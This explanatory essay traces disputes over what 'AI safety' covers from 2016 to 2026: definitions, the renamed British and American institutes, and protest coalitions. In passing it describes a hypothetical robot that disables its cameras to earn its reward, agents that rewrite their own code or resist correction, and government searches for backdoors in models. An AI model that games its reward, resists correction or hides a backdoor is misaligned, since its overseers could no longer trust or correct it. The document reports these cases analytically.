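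The separation between the two fields does the most damage when a remedy for one problem makes another worse. In their 2021 preprint, Birhane, Irving and their colleagues warned that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models had also biased the models against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would miss this bias and report a success. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic studies of how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other and who is harmed when they do.

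## What counts as AI safety: definitions and institutions, 2016–2026

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the AI ethics and AI safety literatures. For AI ethics, they could take everything published at FAccT and AIES. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they collected papers from database searches and the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Safety researchers also lacked their own conference in 2021, when they met at workshops and panels inside larger AI conferences, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021).

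Boundary work is sociologists' term for the ways a group decides and announces who and what belongs to its field. Conference reviewers settle many disputes about a field's limits by accepting or rejecting papers, but in AI safety, more of them have had to be settled in open argument. The outcome can determine who gets a grant and which harms a government laboratory tests for.

### Accidents in an office and on the road

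*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set much of the field's early technical agenda by treating the worry about AI as a question of accidents. Dario Amodei and his five co-authors describe an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind, but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. They discuss five problems and illustrate each with a robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
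- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and nobody has time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned its job in a factory, and uses the same harsh chemicals in the office.

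Amodei and his co-authors assigned superintelligence to a separate "futurist community" and thought that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They listed fairness and privacy as "related problems" and supported work on them, but did not study them. So neither human extinction nor racial bias was the main subject of a leading 2016 paper on AI safety, although people later argued over which of them the term should cover.

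Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, looked for real failures that fitted three of the five problems. They worked at the AI Now Institute and probably wrote the paper around 2020, since it cites nothing later. For safe exploration they chose two fatal crashes. In one, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at her phone. Uber had foreseen that operators might be inattentive, and its managers could review how they behaved but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe give the official cause as the company's "inadequate safety culture", but the investigators blamed the operator's inattention first and treated the culture as a reason for it.

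The other crash happened in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to tell the white side of a truck from the sky. Unlike the machines in MIRI's shutdown puzzles, the car allowed its driver to take over at any moment, but he had come to rely on it and did nothing.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect shows a problem with the definition. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. The company got the better recommendations it wanted, but its customers bore the risk. A definition based on the designer's intention will miss harms that the designer is willing to accept. Raji and Dobbe also include harms from building a system, such as badly paid work labelling disturbing material, which occur even if the finished system behaves perfectly.

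They conclude that safety research should start from case studies, look at ordinary engineering mistakes, and give affected people a way to object. They chose their few cases to make a point, so the cases can't show how often organisations rather than software are at fault. Both cars also failed to recognise what was in front of them, and better perception might have saved two lives. But a researcher who looked only at the software would have missed the role of Uber's managers.

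Technical researchers also widened their list. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the five problems with a later agenda by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which added the monitoring of systems and the safety of the setting where people use them.

### Two attempts to widen the term

By the summer of 2023 governments had begun to fund AI safety, and its definition mattered to more people. In July the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* (Lazar and Nelson 2023). They noted that Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, and that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current products.

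Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions that use it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They argued that companies and governments use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights and democracy, and that making AI safe therefore includes protecting both. They used the word "safety" for concerns that the AI ethics community had long held, and did not ask anyone to stop working on advanced AI.

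In November, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the meeting's purpose as finding out how AI safety could reduce both present and future harms. The Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reported that participants noticed that much safety work left out community advocacy groups, but were unsure what role these groups should have.

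Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to settle what counts as AI safety in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) by looking at what safety researchers publish. They feared that equating safety with existential risk would exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of academic papers for titles, abstracts and keywords that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They added 117 more, some of them not peer-reviewed, by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, and read and labelled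 the remaining 383.

They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. From most to least common, they were:

1. noisy or unusual data
2. lack of monitoring, including systems nobody can explain
3. badly specified systems
4. lack of control over what a system does
5. unsafe exploration
6. deliberate attacks
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that rewrites its own code or resists correction

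The few papers directly about existential risk fell into the smallest group. The most common work was developing and testing algorithms, for instance to classify images correctly when some training labels are wrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the work that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that the field should welcome people with different motives.

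Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search terms account for much of this result. Engineers use the word "robust" routinely, so a search for it will find many engineering papers. The review also leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they acknowledge. It shows that a large, practical literature on safety exists, but not that this literature is typical of work by people who call themselves the AI safety community.

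The review is even less useful for deciding whether fairness belongs to safety, because "fair" and "bias" were not search terms and discrimination is not one of its eight types. The "everyone" in its title consists largely of engineers whom neither side of the public dispute had thought much about.

### If safety means preventing harm

Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, approached the question from the opposite direction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, ask what the term ought to mean. Their answer, which they call the Safety Conception, is that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. The consequence for fairness takes two premises:

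1. AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.
2. Biased software harms people, and much fairness research aims to prevent or reduce that harm.

Conclusion: much fairness research is AI safety research.

Many safety researchers would accept the first premise if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they often don't act on it. They distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are using, from the operative concept, which guides how they apply a word. Wikipedia, for example, defined AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but added that the field was particularly concerned with existential risks. According to its welcome page, the Alignment Forum exists because of the danger that powerful, misaligned AI poses to civilisation.

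Harding and Kirk-Giannini identify two narrower concepts at work. In the Catastrophic Conception, safety research concerns catastrophes from future systems. In the Engineering Conception, it has to use the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. The three definitions sort research differently:

| Research project | Any harm | Catastrophe only | Engineering only |
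|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring racial bias in lending software | In | Out | Depends on the method |
| Arguing that most machines would seek resources | In | In | Out |
| Detecting unusual inputs to a current model | In | Only if the lesson carries over to future systems | In |
| Designing a licence for the largest models | In | In | Out |

They judge each definition by whether it explains why typical safety projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm. On the first test, the Catastrophic Conception is a poor fit for most technical work, which uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained such material. The Engineering Conception excludes Bostrom's arguments, which a history of AI safety would normally include. A definition broader than the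 Safety Conception would take in projects with no connection to harm, so it would not explain what the field's projects have in common.

For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one for each definition. The first funds whatever is likely to prevent the most harm and consults whoever knows most about preventing it. Another does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. Either restriction can rule out a project that would have prevented more harm than the one funded instead. They also describe a kind of gatekeeping. Two teams might run the same experiment on a current model, but only the team that already believes in catastrophic risk will think to describe it as preparation for a future one, so only that team's paper will count as safety.

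Safety researchers may fear that work on catastrophic risk would get less attention in the broader field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it does not, whereas anyone who accepts Bostrom's calculation will be sure that it does. The new definition would therefore not settle the argument over priorities, which would continue inside the field.

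The comparison also favors the first community from the start, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by merit, which is difficult whatever a community calls itself. A hospital wants to prevent every kind of illness, but the doctors in its heart unit don't have to weigh each operation against the needs of the skin clinic. The argument gives whoever controls the whole budget a good reason not to exclude any harm in advance, but it is a weaker reason for every group of specialists to cover everything.

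The Safety Conception also leaves out some of the ethics community's concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place questions of power, legitimacy and accountability mostly outside safety. They see accountability as chiefly a matter of justice for people already harmed. For example, a defendant may be owed an explanation of why a court trusted a risk score, even if giving it prevents no future harm. Fairness research would count as AI safety, but researchers would still have to do the rest of AI ethics under another name.

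They want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places, companies to combine their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and safety funders to consider projects that don't mention catastrophe.

### The case for a narrow word

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made a milder version of the point, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. A term that covers every drawback of software conveys very little.

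Albergotti compares AI safety to the American agency that protects people from physical harm at work. The agency would do that job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. The comparison is fair, but the United States has a separate commission for discrimination at work. A narrow remit does little damage when another body has the powers and money to deal with what the remit leaves out.

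The work can also require different methods. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon requires secret information that only governments hold, and it must be done before release. Some tests for discrimination need records of how people use a system once it is on sale. The same staff could learn to do both kinds of testing, but separate teams could also do them.

The most practical worry was that mixing bioweapons with content moderation could make conservatives see AI safety as "woke AI", as someone at a March 2024 meeting of White House advisers told Albergotti. Google's Gemini had just caused an uproar with its pictures of the American founders. Yudkowsky guessed that people who study bias were broadening the word "safety" to kill efforts to prevent human extinction. He offered no evidence, and the simpler explanation is that they wanted a share of the attention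 and money that the word had begun to attract.

Nelson replied that nobody was broadening the definition of safety. She said that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always understood it broadly, and that the British government had tried to narrow it. The 2016 paper suggests a more complicated history. It treated fairness as a field related to safety but separate from it, which counts against Nelson's account. It treated the futurists' work the same way, so it doesn't support Yudkowsky either.

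Some people doubted that the term "AI safety" was worth claiming. In a London speech in November 2023, Kamala Harris had defined it as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), who directs policy at Data & Society, observed in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that even this speech, which many people applauded for mentioning current harms, tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, posted on the Alignment Forum itself, Casper objected to equating safety with technical alignment. He finds it convenient for AI companies that their proposed remedy for catastrophe could also bring them trillions of dollars.

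Wang sees an advantage in the vagueness of AI safety, which he calls a "boundary object" because different groups can cooperate on it without agreeing on what it is. Biden could use the word "safety" in his executive order to cover civil rights, jobs and biosecurity. The vagueness becomes a problem when lawmakers have to specify which systems pass. In its Blueprint, the White House asked for protection from discrimination, while SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. Wang points out that a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

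### A broad report and a joint association

Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio and partly inspired by the UN climate panel's reports. It was to summarise existing research without recommending policies, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The malfunctions include bias as well as loss of control, and the wider effects include lost jobs, breaches of privacy and environmental damage.

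Bengio's report defines harm broadly but covers only a narrow class of systems. Like the Bletchley summit, it leaves out simpler software such as COMPAS. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the report from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to whole organisations as well as to faulty parts. Dobbe and Raji had earlier made much the same complaint about the cleaning robot.

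The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), led by Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its name includes both communities' terms. This is an easier compromise than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal, because nobody has to accept that ethics is a kind of safety, and questions of justice or legitimacy are welcome whether or not addressing them reduces harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count IASEAI's launch among the signs that the fields are moving closer. They also warn that groups can share a conference but keep to separate sessions and not engage with each other.

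### From safety to security in Britain

The British institute began with a remit almost as broad as that of Bengio's report. At its launch in November 2023, the UK government promised to explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The plan for early tests included biased outputs, privacy and systemic discrimination. A few days later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative at the summit, whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," he replied (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, transcript, 2023).

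On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It was also to work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory on the risks of the most advanced models. Three days earlier in Paris, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had warned against being too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle struck "a very similar note".

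Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement ten days later, he described security risks as the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". That doesn't match the published plan of 2023, but it may still fairly describe what the staff did, since the plan set out only what early tests would "likely" cover.

Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help people adopt AI responsibly. Defenders of a narrow definition recommend this division of labour. But the institute had an arrangement with leading companies to examine their models before release, which the other programmes were not set up to have. The part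 of government best able to look for bias early therefore no longer had bias in its remit.

The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) focused on the military connection and warned that security weaknesses in advanced models make the models themselves a threat to national security.

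The AI safety community lost much less. Kyle cited Bengio's report to support the view that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from criminals. The renamed institute's first grant fund offered up to £200,000 for projects, including work on keeping capable systems under human oversight and control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

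### The American institute becomes CAISI

The American AI Safety Institute was founded under Biden with a mandate that, according to Albergotti, ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would be the industry's main point of contact in government and would test models under voluntary agreements.

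The table compares the concerns that each government named when it launched or renamed its institute.

| Concern | UK, November 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Loss of human control | Named | Named | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Excluded | Not named |
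| Privacy | Named | Not named | Not named |
| AI from rival countries | Not named | Models from any country | Named |

Unlike the British change, the American one was a loss for both the AI ethics and AI safety communities. The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Researchers can't demonstrate a loss of control over machines that don't yet exist, although small experiments might qualify. CAISI was also to look for backdoors and other hidden, malicious behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries, whereas safety researchers look for such behaviour in any model, wherever it was made. Two further tasks, assessing the state of international competition in AI and guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules, had little to do with safety by anyone's definition.

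Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. The statement supports both readings, since the centre kept its tests for weapons and cyberattacks but also gained a duty to promote the industry it was testing.

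Supporters of a narrow definition could say that events had proved them right, because "safety" had come to suggest censorship and the tests that survived were those for weapons and cyberattacks. But a narrow focus may not have been enough to keep "safety" in an institute's name. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, maintained that it had concentrated on security "from the start", yet the institute lost the word four months before its American counterpart did.

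## Protest, party politics and the wider public, 2025–2026

People from outside the AI ethics and AI safety communities joined the debate while British and American officials were renaming their safety institutes. Small-town residents objected to data centres, actors feared for their jobs, and parents worried about what chatbots were telling their children. Few of them cared whether their complaints counted as ethics or safety, and safety organisers began asking for their support.

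### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence open letter calling for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people initially signed it, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

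The first signatories were an unusual mix. Hardin's announcement for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed, as did two evangelical leaders, the rapper will.i.am and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. In *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

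The signatories could agree partly because they did not have to give the same reason. The preamble lists economic obsolescence and lost freedoms before extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, spoke of human rights and inequality, while Russell spoke of the chance of extinction that developers themselves admit. Their agreement resembles the "incompletely theorized agreement" that Stix and Maas had recommended in 2021. The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Russell denied that it was a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

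Few people from AI ethics appear in the announcement. It names Paolo Benanti, a theologian who advises the pope on AI, but not Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Kate Crawford or Joy Buolamwini. Their absence doesn't show that they were asked or that they refused. But Gebru and Bender had reason not to sign. They objected to talk of "powerful digital minds" in their reply to the 2023 pause letter, and someone who considers superintelligence a sales pitch may not want to sign a document that treats it as a product due within ten years.

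### From MIRI's offices to the street

For most of its history, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) avoided mass campaigning. Many safety researchers feared that publicity would start an AI race. According to Transformer, they had some evidence for this, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares toured with the book, and in February 2026 he and Yudkowsky hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at their offices in Berkeley.

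In September 2025 two other campaigners, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks. They wanted Google to promise to stop releasing models if every other company did the same. They ended the strike for health reasons before Google had agreed to anything. Four months later, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered "I think so" when a journalist at Davos asked whether he would advocate a pause that all the other companies joined.

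Trazzi took the same demand to San Francisco on 21 March 2026, when protesters from the group Stop the AI Race marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, a first-hand report, puts the crowd at 200 and calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Earlier protests had drawn about 25 people. Campbell (2026) reported only "dozens" in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, a local television report. Most of the marchers were men and nearly all were white, according to Transformer. Several speakers talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, but most of the crowd came because they feared that AI would kill everyone.

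Companies often defend their speed by arguing that a rival would carry on if they stopped. A conditional pause is a clever demand because public promises from all of them would remove that excuse. The narrow demand also attracted people who would have avoided a general protest against AI. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, says he joined a second march in July because the demand was narrow. But the companies would still need a way to check on one another, and Trazzi left such details out, which helped to keep his supporters together. A chief executive who expects at least one rival to refuse can also make the promise without expecting to have to keep it, so Hassabis's answer doesn't show that a pause is any closer.

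Trazzi told Understanding AI that he had wanted a protest the companies' leaders and employees could support, rather than the largest one possible. Other events drew much bigger crowds. In September 2025, hundreds of people attended a planning commission meeting about a data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. The commission usually has an audience of about three. More than a hundred people spoke against the project, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m.

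### Data centres, unions and Congress

After residents of Howell Township opposed a data centre, the town suspended data-centre development for six months and the developer withdrew. Across the United States, companies cancelled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, according to figures from the news site Heatmap cited by Understanding AI. The projects represented over $50 billion of planned spending. Companies cancelled 40 percent of the projects that faced opposition, although some of those might have failed anyway and developers can build elsewhere. One company that gave up on a site in Matthews, North Carolina, proposed a similar project a hundred miles north.

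On 25 March 2026, four days after the San Francisco march, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented a bill to stop all such construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Sanders listed the economy, democracy, privacy and emotional well-being among the things at stake, and ended with "our very survival as human beings on this planet". The American Association of University Professors and a nurses' union endorsed the bill.

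The left was divided over it. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) presents the local protests as the diverse working-class coalition that socialists have always wanted. In the same magazine, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) replies that stopping construction won't produce democratic control over the technology. The bill had almost no chance of passing because Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. Still, Senator Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, said that its sponsors were "getting at" a real concern, and he too called job losses and child safety urgent problems.

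Safety advocates who join the data-centre campaigns have to tolerate arguments they think are wrong. Almost two thirds of the speakers in Howell Township mentioned water. Understanding AI considers that worry greatly exaggerated, since data centres use little water compared with farms or factories. It finds more merit in complaints about electricity bills. Many local opponents don't think the industry's description of its critics fits them. "I've been called a lot of things, but doomers is a new one", a Sierra Club director in Arizona told a reporter for the *Miami Herald*.

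### The Pro-Human Declaration

The Future of Life Institute made the most ambitious attempt to bring these groups together. On 4 March 2026 in New Orleans, a coalition it had assembled issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. They include a ban on superintelligence, rules against chatbots that exploit children's affections, labels for AI-generated content, limits on monopolies and criminal penalties for some executives. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced support from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and from the actors' union, a teachers' union and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Bannon and Rice signed again.

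Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, also signed the declaration. In 2023 she had called the danger of extinction from AI a ghost story, and she may have signed because of the declaration's rules on privacy and corporate power. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed as well, but Gebru and Bender did not.

The 33 principles cover family bonds, religious liberty and legal personhood for machines, but none is about bias, discrimination, police use of face recognition or the pay of data labellers. The coalition therefore took up some present-day harms but not the ones that AI ethics researchers had studied longest. The omission may have made it easier for conservatives to sign, since some of them associated work on bias with "woke AI".

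The institute was also doing practical work on harms that its critics had accused it of ignoring. Five days after the New Orleans announcement, it reported that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. In February it had begun an advertising campaign in five states, with a budget of up to $8 million.

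A second organisation, Humans First, came out of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) calls it a conservative group. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was a leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She said the "monster of social media" had moved her to get involved. But Humans First also employs Alex McCoy to build support on the left.

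### A broad movement or a narrow one

McCoy is among those who think AI safety advocates cannot succeed alone. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI in some form, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. Safety advocates can't outspend the industry, whose political network Leading the Future has reported raising more than $75 million. They therefore need allies who bring votes, and those allies are more likely to march about jobs, surveillance or their children than about extinction. McCoy thinks these problems have a common cause in a small group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account.

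John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, holds a similar view, although his own main concern is extinction. He imagines a family in Ohio whose father is uneasy about AI at work. A company is building a data centre behind the school, one child spends hours with ChatGPT, and another wants to leave college for a construction job. Sherman wants safety advocates to start with whatever worries that family. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the Frame Fellowship for AI safety video makers, adds that people in the field rarely try anything without proof that it works. There is no such proof for making the movement more diverse, because nobody has done it yet.

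Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a mass movement could waste the AI safety community's two best assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He expects a campaign about everything, an "omnicause", would drop existential risk as soon as legislators began to bargain. Measures that attract mass support may also be poor policy. McCoy calls this attitude "anti-politics".

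Leicht's objection is stronger against some demands than others. A ban on American data centres might only send them abroad, and OpenAI has announced a very large one in the United Arab Emirates. A rule that stops chatbots flirting with teenagers does nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. But independent testing before release, or liability for the harm a model causes, could help against both kinds of danger. A coalition that asked for those measures would still have something for safety advocates after the bargaining.

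Cooperation has been mixed so far. In 2024, the actors' union endorsed SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed. In London on 28 February 2026, Pause AI marched with a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, attended and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood generically hostile to big technology companies. In a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed one Democrat, while a political fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed her opponent, who narrowly won.

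Leicht's fear for the community's reputation also has some basis. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that a "proper reaction" to the AI race would be to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on Pause AI's online forum. Pause AI condemned the attack, but many Instagram and Reddit users cheered it. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate campaigning have not led to the violence one might expect, though a single attack can't settle whether that is right.

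### What AI ethics researchers make of it

In a 2026 manifesto, *Stanford, are you awake?*, a group of students and scholars called Critical AI argues against centring the AI debate on superintelligence. They complain that speculative risks get disproportionate attention and blame money from AI laboratories, large technology companies and effective altruist groups. They want people to notice harms such as surveillance, military use, environmental damage from data centres, hidden labour, and chatbots that flatter vulnerable users. They want governments to treat AI as a "normal technology", with rules for each sector, as for aviation or electricity. They say they are not calling for a ban or a moratorium, so they disagree with both Sanders and Yudkowsky.

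The manifesto welcomes like-minded groups, but its complaint about effective altruist money would apply to much of the safety movement. Even so, David Evan Harris, a scholar at Berkeley, signed both the manifesto, which rejects any ban, and the Pro-Human Declaration, which demands one. Signatories evidently don't always endorse every line of what they sign.

In September 2026 Gebru was still arguing that stories about extinction can distract from present harms and from the people responsible for them, according to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today's harms* (2026). Duran (2026) introduces a podcast interview with her, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the whole apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and power. He adds that she considers AI data centres not really necessary. Her view of data centres is closer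 to that of Howell Township's residents than to that of Critical AI's Stanford authors, who want better rules for the technology.

Some trade unionists feel the same discomfort. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Many of them see AI as the latest tool for automation and surveillance, and think companies exaggerate how fast it is improving, while safety advocates worry because it is improving so fast. The two groups can support the same bill, but each will think the other's argument is mistaken and helps the companies.

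In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the prospect of superintelligence but still wants AI companies to change course, because he thinks their pursuit of it is already doing damage. On this view, campaigners can object to what people are doing to build superintelligence without knowing whether it will ever arrive.

### The resignations and the surge of attention

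In September 2026 Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic reached far more people than any of the marches. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Bengio published an appeal urging safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

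Bengio's appeal broke with a long-standing practice in the safety community, whose careers advisers had sent recruits to OpenAI and Anthropic in the hope of influencing the companies from inside. It also brought his thinking close to Gebru's when she founded DAIR in 2021. Both think employees are badly placed to restrain what the companies are building, although they still disagree about what that is.

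That September, the American public broadcaster NPR published a guide to who was who in the debate, which described more than two sides. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, an introduction for journalists new to the subject, also describes several camps. Justen notes that Bannon and the liberal senator Elizabeth Warren ended up supporting the same AI bill. He discloses at the top that he works for a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* had already described three factions in 2023. By 2026, a guide to the debate also had to cover unions, churches and rural planning meetings.

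No published count seems to show whether coverage of present-day harms rose or fell during the surge. A good count would compare the number of stories about each harm, and each harm's share of all AI coverage, before and after Coxon's post. Some signs suggest that coverage rose. As in 2023, reporters had a reason to call sceptics such as Gebru, and local news outlets were already covering data centres, which a post on X could not easily displace.

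Some present-day harms may have received more attention than others, however. Organised groups campaign on jobs, children and electricity bills, and they keep reporters supplied with stories. Someone refused a loan because of a faulty algorithm may not know that the algorithm was responsible, and has no equivalent of the planning meetings where residents can object to data centres. If any subject lost attention in the autumn of 2026, it was more likely bias than data centres, and competition from other present-day harms could be as much the cause as talk of extinction.

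### What the polls asked

Campaigners on every side claim public support, and most can cite polls as evidence. The results below depend heavily on what pollsters asked.

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic Foundation, 2025 | Various concerns about AI | Existential risk came last in every demographic group |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | How advanced AI should develop | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever; 5% favoured fast, unregulated development |
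| NBC News, early 2026 | Their impression of AI | 26% positive, 46% negative |
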